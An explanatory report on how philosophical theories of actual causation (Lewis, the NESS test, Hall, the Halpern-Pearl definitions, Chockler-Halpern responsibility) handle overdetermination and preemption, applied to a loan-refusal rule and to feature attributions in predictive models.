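# How feature attributions divide credit among redundant causes

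## Redundant causes and feature attributions: the basic cases

An outcome has redundant causes when two or more factors are present and any one of them would have been enough to produce it. For example, two rocks hit a bottle at the same instant, or a bank refuses a loan to someone whose income is too low and whose debts are too high. Feature attributions are sets of numbers, one for each input to a predictive model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to a single output. When a model's decision had more than one sufficient ground, an attribution method could plausibly give each ground full credit, half credit or none. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about which factors count as causes in such cases, and most of the examples and vocabulary come from them.

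### One loan rule in three versions

Suppose a lender recognises two grounds for refusing a loan, an annual income under $30,000 and debts over $20,000. An applicant earns $24,000 and owes $26,000, so both grounds apply. The cause of the refusal depends on how the lender uses the two grounds.

Under the *two-check rule*, the lender refuses if either ground holds, and its program checks both before deciding. Our applicant fails both checks. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more factors are present and active, and each alone would have been enough for the outcome.

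Under the *income-first rule*, the lender again refuses if either ground holds, but the program checks income first and closes the file as soon as an applicant fails. This applicant fails the income check, so the program never opens the debt record. This is preemption, in which one sufficient factor brings about the outcome and stops another that would otherwise have done so. The high debt is the preempted backup, because it would have led to a refusal if the applicant had passed the income check.

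Under the *joint rule*, the lender refuses only applicants who have both a low income and large debts. Our applicant had both, and removing either would have prevented the refusal. This is joint necessity, which involves no redundancy, and we include it for contrast.

The applicant's file is the same each time, and so is the answer.

### The philosophers' cases

David Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, distinguishes two kinds of redundant causation. In symmetrical cases, both candidates have an equal claim to be causes, while in asymmetrical cases it is plain that one candidate caused the effect and the other did not. He used "overdetermination" only for the symmetrical cases and "preemption" for all the asymmetrical ones. This report follows his usage, though some writers call every kind of redundancy overdetermination.

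In the usual symmetrical case, two people throw rocks that strike a bottle at once. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, uses two vandals and a window, and explains that a real tie requires that neither rock arrives first and neither knocks the other off course. This takes some luck with rocks but not with the two-check rule, because the program runs both checks on every file.

Now suppose Suzy throws slightly before Billy. Her rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's equally well-aimed rock passes through the place where the bottle stood. In this case, called *late preemption*, nothing interferes with Billy's throw until the bottle has already shattered.

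In *early preemption*, something stops the backup sooner than in late preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. One pulls her trigger, and the other sees her do it and doesn't shoot. The income-first rule has this structure, since a failed income check ends the review before the debt check can start. A lender could also produce late preemption if two departments reviewed applications separately. The income department might send a refusal on Monday, and the debt department might reach the same conclusion on Wednesday.

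A stranger variety is *trumping*, in which one factor overrides another without interrupting it. *Trumping Preemption* (Schaffer, 2000) introduced it with a law of magic under which the first spell cast on a given day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn the prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and the prince becomes a frog at midnight. Merlin's spell seems to be the cause, although nothing intercepted Morgana's. Lewis preferred an example in which a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank in any conflict, advance. He thought they advance because of the major. He admitted that hearing a major might block the sergeant's signal somewhere in a soldier's brain, which would make this ordinary preemption, but he thought it at least possible that no such block exists.

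Some philosophers doubt that trumping is a distinct kind of redundant causation. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, describes a safe that responds at midnight to the first lock command of the day. Remote control A sends a command at six in the morning and remote control B sends one at noon. How to classify the case depends on when the mechanism selects a command. If it selects A's command at six, B's command is never in a position to lock the safe, and the case is early preemption. If it compares the times only at midnight, both commands remain sufficient to the end, and the structure is closer to overdetermination. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also sees little reason to count trumping as preemption, though his argument is different.

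Bernstein's question also applies to lending. Suppose the program runs both checks, the applicant fails both, and the lender's policy is that income takes precedence when both grounds apply. If the policy disables the result of the debt check, income has preempted debt. If the policy only determines which reason goes in the letter, the refusal is overdetermined, and the applicant learns only one of its two grounds.

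### The but-for test

The simplest test of whether a factor caused an outcome is the but-for test, which counts the factor as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a remark by David Hume in 1748 and describes Lewis's 1973 theory as its first thorough development. The test concerns *actual causes*, the factors that caused a particular outcome, rather than factors that tend to cause outcomes of that kind. For example, low income may lead to refusals in general but play no part in a particular one.

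We run the test on the loan rule by changing one of the applicant's figures to an acceptable one, keeping the other the same, and applying the rule again. We use an income of $45,000 and debts of $5,000 as the acceptable figures.

| Rule | Only income changed | Only debts changed | Both changed | Causes on the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-check | Refused, on debts | Refused, on income | Approved | Neither |
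| Income-first | Refused, on debts | Refused, on income | Approved | Neither |
| Joint | Approved | Approved | Approved | Income and debts |

The test gives the expected verdict on the joint rule. Its verdicts in the other two rows are problems, though not equally serious ones. Under the two-check rule, the test finds no single cause of a refusal, even though correcting both figures would have secured the loan. Lewis thought our judgments about such ties were too unsettled to count against a theory, since we might call each factor a cause, or say that only the pair is a cause. Schaffer (2003) disagrees and argues that each factor is a cause in its own right.

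Under the income-first rule, the low income alone caused the refusal, because the program closed the file when the applicant failed the income check. If the income had been adequate, the program would have checked the debts and refused anyway, so the but-for test fails to identify the low income as a cause. Lewis regarded cases like this as a severe test for any analysis of causation, because our opinion about them is so clear.

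A sufficiency test, which calls a factor a cause if it was enough by itself, also gives wrong answers in some cases. Schaffer (2003) considers a simple version, on which one event causes another if its occurrence, together with the laws of nature, guarantees the other. If the lender's rule takes the place of the laws, both grounds are causes under the two-check rule, which is at least defensible. But both are also causes under the income-first rule, even though the program never opened the debt record, and neither is a cause under the joint rule, even though both plainly mattered. The sufficiency test therefore counts too many causes in preemption cases, where the but-for test counts too few. Most of the repairs philosophers have proposed keep the but-for idea and add conditions to it.

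The same difficulty arises in neural network research, where a common method is to switch off one internal component and see whether the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers two neurons, either of which can drive a third nearly to its maximum. When both are active, switching off one barely lowers the third because the other keeps it near its maximum, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Mueller's example is hypothetical, and he wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had already documented preemption, where some components take over when an experimenter disables others.

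Mueller expects tests that switch off one component at a time to find the preempting component and miss only its backup. That seems right if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. But if it makes up for all of it, as the debt check does under the income-first rule, switching off the preempting component doesn't change the output, so the tests miss both components.

### Models, features, baselines and attributions

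Here, a *model* is a procedure that takes in facts about a case, called *features*, and returns an output such as a decision, a score or a probability. People may write the procedure by hand, or a computer may fit it to records of past cases. The loan rule is a small model with two features, income and debts, and an output of 1 for a refusal or 0 for an approval. A commercial credit model may have hundreds of features, and no one can find the reason for a refusal by reading its formula.

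Someone usually still has to give a reason. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. A lender can produce this statement by computing an attribution for the applicant's file, ranking the features by score, and naming the top ones. Developers use the same scores to look for mistakes, such as heavy reliance on a feature that should be irrelevant. Hospitals and insurers use them in similar ways. The scores appeal to all these users because they concern a single decision, whereas a general description of the model covers all its decisions at once.

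An *attribution* gives each feature a number that is said to measure its contribution to one output. An income of $24,000, for example, contributes to a refusal only by comparison with some other income the applicant might have had. The *baseline* is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that a method uses for this comparison.

Our baseline is a customer with an income of $45,000 and debts of $5,000, whom the lender would approve under any version of the rule. The output is 0 for this customer and 1 for our applicant, so the attribution must explain a difference of 1. The crudest method moves one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls, which is a numerical version of the but-for test. Under the two-check rule, income and debts both score 0, which leaves the whole difference unexplained. Under the joint rule, each scores 1, for a total of 2.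 Many of the better-known methods avoid both problems by requiring the scores to add up to the difference. The most prominent of these is Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose the reference customer also earns $24,000 but owes only $5,000. Under the joint rule, the lender approves this customer. The two files differ only in their debts, so debts get all the credit for the applicant's refusal. Under the two-check rule, the lender refuses this customer too, so the difference in output is 0 and there is no credit to divide. A lender might instead compare the applicant with its whole pool of applicants. If it refuses 30 per cent of them, the average output is 0.3 and the scores must sum to 0.7.

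Researchers who switch off parts of neural networks face a similar choice, because they must decide what value counts as "off". Mueller describes the usual options: zero, the component's average over a sample of text, or its value on a different input. None of these is neutral. He borrows an example in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle. The average is the centre of the circle, a state that the pair never occupies, just as a baseline customer made of averages can have a combination of features that no real customer has.

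### Two senses of redundancy

People call features redundant for two quite different reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One kind of redundancy comes from the model's rule. Low income and high debt are redundant under the two-check rule because either is enough for refusal, however often they occur together. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 200 have low incomes, 100 have high debts and 20 have both. High debt then occurs in 10% of people with low incomes (20 of 200) and 10% of everyone else (80 of 800), so knowing an applicant's income gives no information about their debts. Either problem would still be enough to refuse the 20 applicants who have both.

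Redundancy can also be in the data. Suppose the lender's file lists both annual and monthly salary for employees on a steady wage. Each figure determines the other, so an analyst could delete either column without losing information. But if the lender's rule uses only the annual figure, the monthly figure is not sufficient for any decision, and changing it in the file would not change the decision.

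The two senses can also coincide. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose annual salary is below $30,000 or whose monthly salary is below $2,500. Our applicant, who earns $24,000 a year, or $2,000 a month, fails both conditions, and anyone who fails one must fail the other. Schaffer (2003) uses a similar physical example to answer the objection that overdetermination requires an improbable coincidence. When a big rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough, and the halves always arrive together because physical forces bind them. For the salary rule, the but-for test requires imagining someone who earns $45,000 a year at a steady $2,000 a month. The program will return an answer for that file even though no such employee exists.

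Whether two features carry the same information can depend on the sample of cases. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron responds to geographical terms and a second to political terms, and both help a third to predict the names of countries. The first two neurons may be almost impossible to tell apart on a narrow set of texts, though a more varied set would separate them. Whether a feature is sufficient under a fixed rule does not depend on the sample.

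### The truth tables

Two features, each present or absent, give only four kinds of applicant, so we can write out every version of the loan rule in full. We write 1 when a ground for refusal holds and when the lender refuses.

| Low income | High debt | Two-check rule | Income-first rule | Joint rule | Does the debt check run under the income-first rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
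| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Our applicant is in the bottom row, where all three rules result in refusal. The two-check rule and the income-first rule give the same result in every row, while the joint rule differs from them in the two middle rows.

The algebra gives the same result. *L* stands for low income and *D* for high debt. Under the two-check rule, the lender approves only if both grounds are absent, so the output is 1 − (1 − *L*)(1 − *D*), which multiplies out to *L* + *D* − *LD*. Under the income-first rule, the output is 1 if *L* is 1 and *D* otherwise, so it is *L* + (1 − *L*)*D*, which also equals *L* + *D* − *LD*. The overdetermined and preempted versions therefore compute the same function in the mathematical sense, and putting the debt check first would not change it. The joint rule computes *LD* instead.

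The case of Suzy and Billy raises the same problem. A description that covers only who threw and whether the bottle shattered treats the two throwers alike. As *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains, we can show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown, since the shattering then depends on her throw. But the same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause, which is wrong. Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. For the loan rule, the corresponding addition is the last column of the table, which records whether the debt check ran. That fact is neither an input to the decision nor its output, so a method that works only from inputs and outputs cannot use it.

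## Which redundant factors count as causes

Under the income-first rule, the low income is the cause because the debt check never ran. Older theories of causation use such facts to trace the steps that led from a factor to the outcome, while the most influential recent theory uses them to repeat the but-for test with some of those steps held fixed.

### Lewis on chains and influence

In his 1973 theory, Lewis used the term *dependence* for the relation that the but-for test identifies. He counted an event as a cause if it starts a chain of events leading to the effect, in which each event depends on the one before, even if the event doesn't pass the but-for test directly.

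Chains of dependence handle early preemption well. Suppose the income-first program finds that the applicant's income is too low and closes the file, and the income check then sends an instruction to the office that writes refusal letters. If the income had been adequate, the income check would not have sent the instruction. If the instruction had gone missing, no refusal would have gone out, because the program had already closed the file and would not have run the debt check. The refusal therefore depends on the instruction, which depends on the low income, so the low income is a cause. No chain starts from the high debts, because the program never read them.

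To find out what would have happened without the instruction, we leave everything earlier as it was, including the closed file, and remove only the instruction. We don't reason that the instruction could only have been missing if the income had been adequate, in which case the debt check would have run and the applicant would still have got a refusal. Lewis ruled out this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call *backtracking*.

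The theory fails in cases of late preemption. In the earlier example of the lender with two departments, the income department sends its refusal on Monday and the debt department reaches the same conclusion on Wednesday. Nothing has stopped the debt department by Monday, so if we remove any step in the income department's work, the applicant still gets a refusal on Wednesday. The refusal therefore doesn't depend on any of those steps, and the chain has no last link.

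We could treat a refusal on Monday and a refusal on Wednesday as different events, so that Monday's refusal did depend on the income department. Lewis thought this would count far too many things as causes. A clerk who held up Monday's post for an hour would be a cause of the refusal, because without him it would have come at a different time and so been a different event.

*Causation as Influence* replaced dependence with a more flexible relation, influence. One event influences another if a range of small changes to the first would have led to a range of changes in whether, when or how the second occurred. An event is a cause of another if a chain of influence runs from the first to the second. If Suzy had thrown a little harder or later, the bottle would have shattered differently or later. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. In the loan example, suppose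 the refusal letter quotes the figures that the program used. Under the income-first rule, an income of $22,000 instead of $24,000 would have changed the letter, but debts of $30,000 instead of $26,000 would not.

However, even trivial factors can influence an effect. Billy's rock exerts a minute gravitational pull on Suzy's, so his throw has some influence on the shattering. Lewis replied that we can neglect influences this small, which is reasonable but doesn't settle how large an influence must be to count. The clerk who delays the post also has a real influence on when the letter arrives, which again raises the worry about trivial causes.

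Influence is also hard to apply to a model's output, because an output of 1 has no date or wording. Under the two-check and income-first rules, no change to our applicant's income alone would alter that output, so the low income can count as a cause under the theory only if we describe the refusal in more detail than the output gives.

Lewis's 1973 theory also implies that neither ground is by itself a cause of a refusal under the two-check rule, because the refusal does not depend on either ground and no chain of dependence links either one to it. Lewis did not count this against the theory. He was willing to settle ties by whichever theory did best on the clear cases.

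### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

A second tradition comes from the law. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 work on causation in legal cases inspired two similar tests. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. For example, a short circuit can't burn a house down by itself. It can if there is flammable material nearby and no sprinkler, although the house could also have burned down in some other way.

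The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it.

Under the two-check rule, the set containing only the applicant's low income is sufficient for a refusal, given the lender's rule. Nothing sufficient remains if we remove the low income, so it is a cause. The high debts are a cause for the same reason. Neither is necessary in the larger set that contains both, but a factor only has to be necessary in one sufficient set. Under the joint rule, only the larger set is sufficient, and both grounds are necessary to it, so both are again causes.

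The income-first rule is harder. The lender refuses everyone with high debts, so high debts alone appear to be sufficient, which would make the preempted backup a cause. Wright answers by distinguishing two kinds of sufficiency, a distinction that *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) treats as central to his defence of the test. Conditions are *lawfully* sufficient if we can derive the outcome from them by logic. They are *causally* sufficient only if we can derive it through causal laws whose conditions were all actually met. Under the income-first rule, the law connecting debts to refusals requires the debt check to run. It did not run, so the high debts were not causally sufficient.

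Judea Pearl found the intuition behind the NESS test appealing but thought that the language of logical necessity and sufficiency could not express it. He preferred *structural equations*, which specify how each variable's value results from the values of others. Wright was sceptical of attempts to define causation with such equations. Beckers argues that the two were closer than they realised. Pearl reads each equation as a law that runs only from causes to effects, which is also how Wright describes a causal law. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already shown that a definition modelled on the NESS test agrees with his and Pearl's under certain conditions, which all their examples meet.

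Beckers also wanted a cause to make some difference. He and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a definition that amounts to two requirements: the factor passes the NESS test, and some alternative to it would not have passed. Under the two-check rule, low income meets the second requirement, because an adequate income would have contributed nothing to the refusal. Under the income-first rule, however, an adequate income would have sent the file on to the debt check. It would then have passed the NESS test as a necessary element of a sufficient set that included the high debts, so the actual low income fails the second requirement. In 2020, Beckers weakened that requirement so that preempting causes would pass.

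Unequal contributions raise a different problem. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Every sufficient set must include Julie's dose, and Julie's dose is sufficient without Jane's, so Jane is not a cause of Bob's death on the NESS test. This may seem right if Jane gave him 1% of a lethal dose, but it seems wrong if she gave him 99%, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. Dyrkolbotn prefers to say that anyone who contributed is a cause.

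A defender of the NESS test could reply that a set may include part of Julie's dose. The fact that Julie gave at least half a dose, together with Jane's half, is sufficient for the death, and Jane's half is necessary for that set to be sufficient. The reply works, but it makes Jane a cause however little she gave, even in the 1% case, where the test was supposed to show that she was not a cause.

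### Hall's two concepts

Ned Hall argued in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that no single definition of "cause" could succeed because the word covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test captures. The other is *production*, in which one event brings about another through a connected series of steps. Under the income-first rule, the low income produced the refusal even though the refusal did not depend on it. Under the two-check rule, both grounds produced the refusal, although it depended on neither.

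Dependence can also occur without production. Suppose a manager is about to overturn the decision to refuse our applicant, and an auditor stops her. The refusal stands because of the auditor, but he had no part in the process that produced it. On Hall's view, he is a cause only in the dependence sense.

Suppose a second auditor was there as a backup and would have stopped the manager if the first had not. The refusal no longer depends on the first auditor, and he still did not produce it, yet he seems to be as much a cause as before. A natural response is to hold fixed the fact that the second auditor did nothing. With that fixed, if the first auditor doesn't act either, the manager overturns the refusal, so the refusal again depends on the first auditor. Halpern and Pearl made this step the core of their definition.

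### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The definition applies to a *causal model*, which is a list of variables with a structural equation for each variable the model explains. Background conditions outside the model set the starting values. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we set it to the new value, ignore its own equation, and recalculate every variable that depends on it.

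There are three versions of the definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* sets them side by side. In each, a factor or combination of factors is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if the factor had been different, given some permitted way of fixing other variables.
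3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. The three versions differ only in what the second condition permits. Halpern's 2015 version allows variables to be fixed only at their actual values. A variable held at its actual value to expose a hidden dependence is called a *witness*. Not every cause needs a witness, since anything that passes the ordinary but-for test is a cause in all three versions.

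Halpern and Pass (2025) put the idea more simply in *Causality Without Causal Models*. Roughly, A is a cause of B if, given some true condition C, B would not have happened without A. If C can only state the values of variables, this matches the 2015 definition. Their formulation also works with theories of counterfactuals that allow backtracking, which Lewis excluded.

For Suzy and Billy, the model has five variables, which record whether each of them throws, whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. The equations are as follows:

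- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and we hold Billy's rock at its actual value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
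| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the ordinary but-for test: if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock shatters the bottle instead. In the third row, we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, so the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. To make the shattering depend on Billy's throw in the same way, we would have to suppose that Suzy's rock did not hit. The 2015 version doesn't allow this because her rock did hit, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

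The income-first rule has the same structure, with "refused on income" and "refused on debts" in place of the two hits. The program did not refuse our applicant on debts, so we hold that fixed and raise the income to $45,000. The program then approves the application, so the low income is a cause. Lowering the debts has no effect whatever we hold fixed, because the refusal on income still stands. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict about a bank that rejects women outright and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit, but her gender is the cause of her rejection, because she would have got the loan if she had been a man and still had not failed a credit check. They use witnesses to build a graded score as well as a yes-or-no test.

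Halpern and Pass use another loan example to defend holding some facts fixed while letting others change, a choice that may seem arbitrary. Suppose an applicant's gender affects the decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find the effect of gender through salary alone, we change gender while holding the lender's perception of reliability at its actual value. Witnesses thus let us ask about one route from cause to effect when there are several.

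The two earlier versions allow us to suppose things that did not happen, such as that Billy never threw. To stop the same reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause, Halpern and Pearl added a condition. The outcome must still occur when we keep the candidate cause in place and return other variables on its route to their actual values. If we suppose that Suzy did not throw but Billy did, and return Billy's rock to its actual value, a miss, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw fails the condition.

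Halpern and Pearl strengthened their 2001 definition of causation in 2005 because of an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, A is a cause of the death, because we can suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2005 version adds the condition that the death must also occur when we make only some of these suppositions. If we suppose only that C did not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A is not a cause. A is not a cause under the 2015 version either, and that version doesn't need the added condition, because it only lets us hold things as they actually were and both suppositions are false.

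### One cause or two

The versions give different results for overdetermination. Under the two-check rule, low income alone doesn't qualify as a cause. If we change the income and hold the high debts fixed, the program still refuses the applicant because of the debts, and holding any other fact fixed doesn't change this. If we change both grounds, the program approves the applicant, so on the 2015 version the pair of grounds is the cause of the refusal and each ground is only *part of a cause*. On the 2001 and 2005 versions, we can suppose that the debts were acceptable, which makes the refusal depend on income. We can likewise suppose that the income was acceptable, so each ground is a cause.

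Halpern's 2015 paper presents the change as arguably an advantage, because it distinguishes the two-check rule from the joint rule. Under the joint rule, each ground is a but-for cause and so a cause on every version of the definition. Halpern adds that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on the new definition. Schaffer, who thinks each overdetermining factor is a cause in its own right, could accept the new list of factors and object only to calling them parts of causes. But that label is informative, because if the pair is the cause, correcting one ground won't change the decision.

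Halpern proved that every part of a cause on the 2015 version is a cause on the earlier ones. The reverse doesn't hold, and some of the extra causes are hard to accept. In an example by Jonathan Livengood, candidate A gets 17 votes, candidate B gets 2, and candidate C gets none. B's two voters are causes of A's victory on the earlier versions, but not on the 2015 version. The earlier versions count them because, if eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would have led C by 9 to 8, and one of B's voters could then have produced a tie by choosing C.

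A more serious objection to all three versions is that the verdict depends on which variables we include. Suppose that, under the two-check rule, the lender records one of three reason codes, "income only", "debts only" or "both", and refuses anyone who receives a code. Our applicant's code is "both". We can now hold fixed that the other two codes did not apply. If we correct the income, "both" no longer applies, no code remains, and the lender approves. The same reasoning applies to the debts, so each ground is now a cause in its own right, even on the 2015 version.

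Suppose we include only the code "debts only" and write the rule as "refuse if income is low or if the code is 'debts only'". The low income becomes the sole cause, and the high debts are not part of any cause, although the rule still refuses the same applicants. Algebraically, we have rewritten *L* + *D* − *LD* as *L* + (1 − *L*)*D* and turned overdetermination into preemption.

Halpern discusses the same moves with a forest fire and regards the results as correct. He says that including a variable signals that we care about the mechanism it describes. This defence is weak if two people can describe one event with different variables and both be right about its causes. It is stronger for a computer program, where the code and its log show whether the debt check ran. The objection is strongest when people build a causal model of a system they cannot inspect.

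Two cases can have the same equations but differ in what we would call a cause. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which has the same form as the two-check rule. Few people would say that the antidote caused the survival, but it is a cause on the earlier versions and part of a cause on the 2015 one. Halpern concluded in 2008 that structural equations were not enough, and proposed adding information about what is normal. In a later version of this proposal, with Christopher Hitchcock, we can use a situation to show that something is a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. To show that the antidote mattered, we have to imagine a poisoning, which is less normal than no poisoning, so the antidote no longer counts as a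 cause. Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary judgements about causes depend on normality in this way.

What counts as a cause can also depend on what else someone could have done. In Dyrkolbotn's poisoning case, if Julie could have given Bob no poison, she alone is the cause under the 2015 version, since he would have survived without her dose. But if her only alternative was half a dose, Bob would still have died from her half and Jane's half unless Jane had also held back. Jane then becomes part of the cause, although her own actions are the same. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options.

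Halpern considers a similar case in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. He says it is unclear whether the second company counts as a cause, and suggests that measures of responsibility and blame may deal with such cases better than a definition of causation.

### Removing information instead of adding suppositions

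The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther test whether something is a cause without asking what would have happened in its absence. They start with a causal model and remove facts about what occurred until the model no longer determines whether the outcome occurred. They then put the candidate cause back. It is a cause only if the outcome now follows, and still follows when they restore any of the other actual facts.

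Under the two-check rule, we can remove everything except the equations. A refusal follows if we put back either the low income or the high debts alone, so both are causes. Under the income-first rule, the low income is a cause for the same reason. Putting back the high debts alone also leads to a refusal, because the program will refuse the applicant on income or, failing that, on debts. But if we also restore the fact that the program did not refuse on debts, the refusal no longer follows. The high debts, as the preempted backup, are therefore not a cause.

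Andreas and Günther argue that their approach succeeds where the search for hidden dependence gives bad results. In one standard case, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. If the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival under any version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. If it has a separate variable for each track, we can hold fixed the fact that the train was not on the left-hand track, and the flip becomes a cause.

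But Andreas and Günther also had to amend their first proposal because of switches. They added a condition that a cause must make a difference in a weak sense, so their final analysis still relies on difference-making. It also covers only variables with two values. That is enough for our truth tables, but an income of $24,000 has to be recoded as "low" before the analysis can be applied.

### Where the theories agree

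The next table shows each theory's verdict on our applicant. For the income-first rule, the table assumes that each theory can be applied to the steps the program took. The influence row also assumes that the letter quotes the figures the program used.

| Theory | Two-check rule | Income-first rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of dependence (Lewis, 1973) | Neither ground | Income | Each ground |
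| Chains of influence (Lewis, 2000) | Each ground | Income | Each ground |
| NESS test with causal sufficiency (Wright) | Each ground | Income | Each ground |
| Production (Hall) | Each ground | Income | Each ground |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Each ground | Income | Each ground |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | The pair, with each ground a part | Income | Each ground |
| Removal of information (Andreas and Günther) | Each ground | Income | Each ground |

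The preempted backup is not a cause under any theory in the table. This is partly because philosophers have tested their theories on preemption for decades and revised the ones that failed. The agreement also depends on the extra information. With only the inputs and the output, the high debts become a cause or part of one under the Halpern-Pearl definition.

The disagreement is about ties. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, classify redundant causes by the sequences of events involved, without choosing a theory of causation, and note that researchers still disagree about the correct verdicts. More examples may not resolve this if Lewis was right that our opinions about ties are unsettled. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, thinks we should first ask what function the notion of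 an actual cause serves, and let the answer guide the definition. A person who wants to know which grounds the lender relied on has reason to count each ground separately, while someone who wants to know what would have changed the outcome may find it more useful to consider the pair together.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these theories classify a factor as a cause, part of a cause or neither. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses the 2001 version of the definition to assign each factor a *degree of responsibility*. This is 0 for a factor that is not a cause and otherwise 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor.

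Under the two-check rule, the refusal depends on the low income only after we make one change, correcting the debts. So *k* is 1, and the low income and the high debts each score 1/2. Under the joint rule, the refusal already depends on each ground, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people must change sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the winner's six voters is already decisive and scores 1. In a unanimous vote of 1,001 people, each voter would score 1/501.

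| Case | Other changes needed (*k*) | Score of each cause | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal under the two-check rule | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Refusal under the joint rule | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vote won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Vote won 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The last column shows that the score doesn't divide a fixed amount of credit. The total of 1 for the two-check rule is a coincidence. Shapley values always divide the whole difference in output, so each voter in the unanimous election would get 1/11. A degree of responsibility measures how far an outcome is from changing. Its inverse is the number of changes needed to reverse the result, including the factor's own: two under the two-check rule, one under the joint rule, and six in the unanimous election. Chockler and Halpern propose using the score to measure how well a system tolerates faults, since no single component should have a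 high degree of responsibility in a system with adequate backups.

In preemption, the score of the factor that produced the outcome depends on which situations we may imagine. In the model that records whose rock hits, we can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. This changes nothing from what actually happened, so *k* is 0 and Suzy scores 1. But Chockler and Halpern point out that this means imagining that Billy throws accurately, with no rock in his way, and misses. If we rule that out, we have to suppose that he did not throw. That counts as one change, so Suzy scores 1/2. Similarly, under the income-first rule, the low income scores 1 if we may imagine an applicant with an adequate income and large debts whom the program does not refuse because of the debts, and 1/2 if we may not. The high debts score 0 either way.

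If we are unsure which rule the lender used, we can average each factor's responsibility over the possible rules. Chockler and Halpern similarly define a *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected an action to have, given what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. In the loan example, if the two-check and income-first rules seem equally likely, and we allow the low income a score of 1 under the income-first rule, its expected score is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. The expected score for the high debts is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4.

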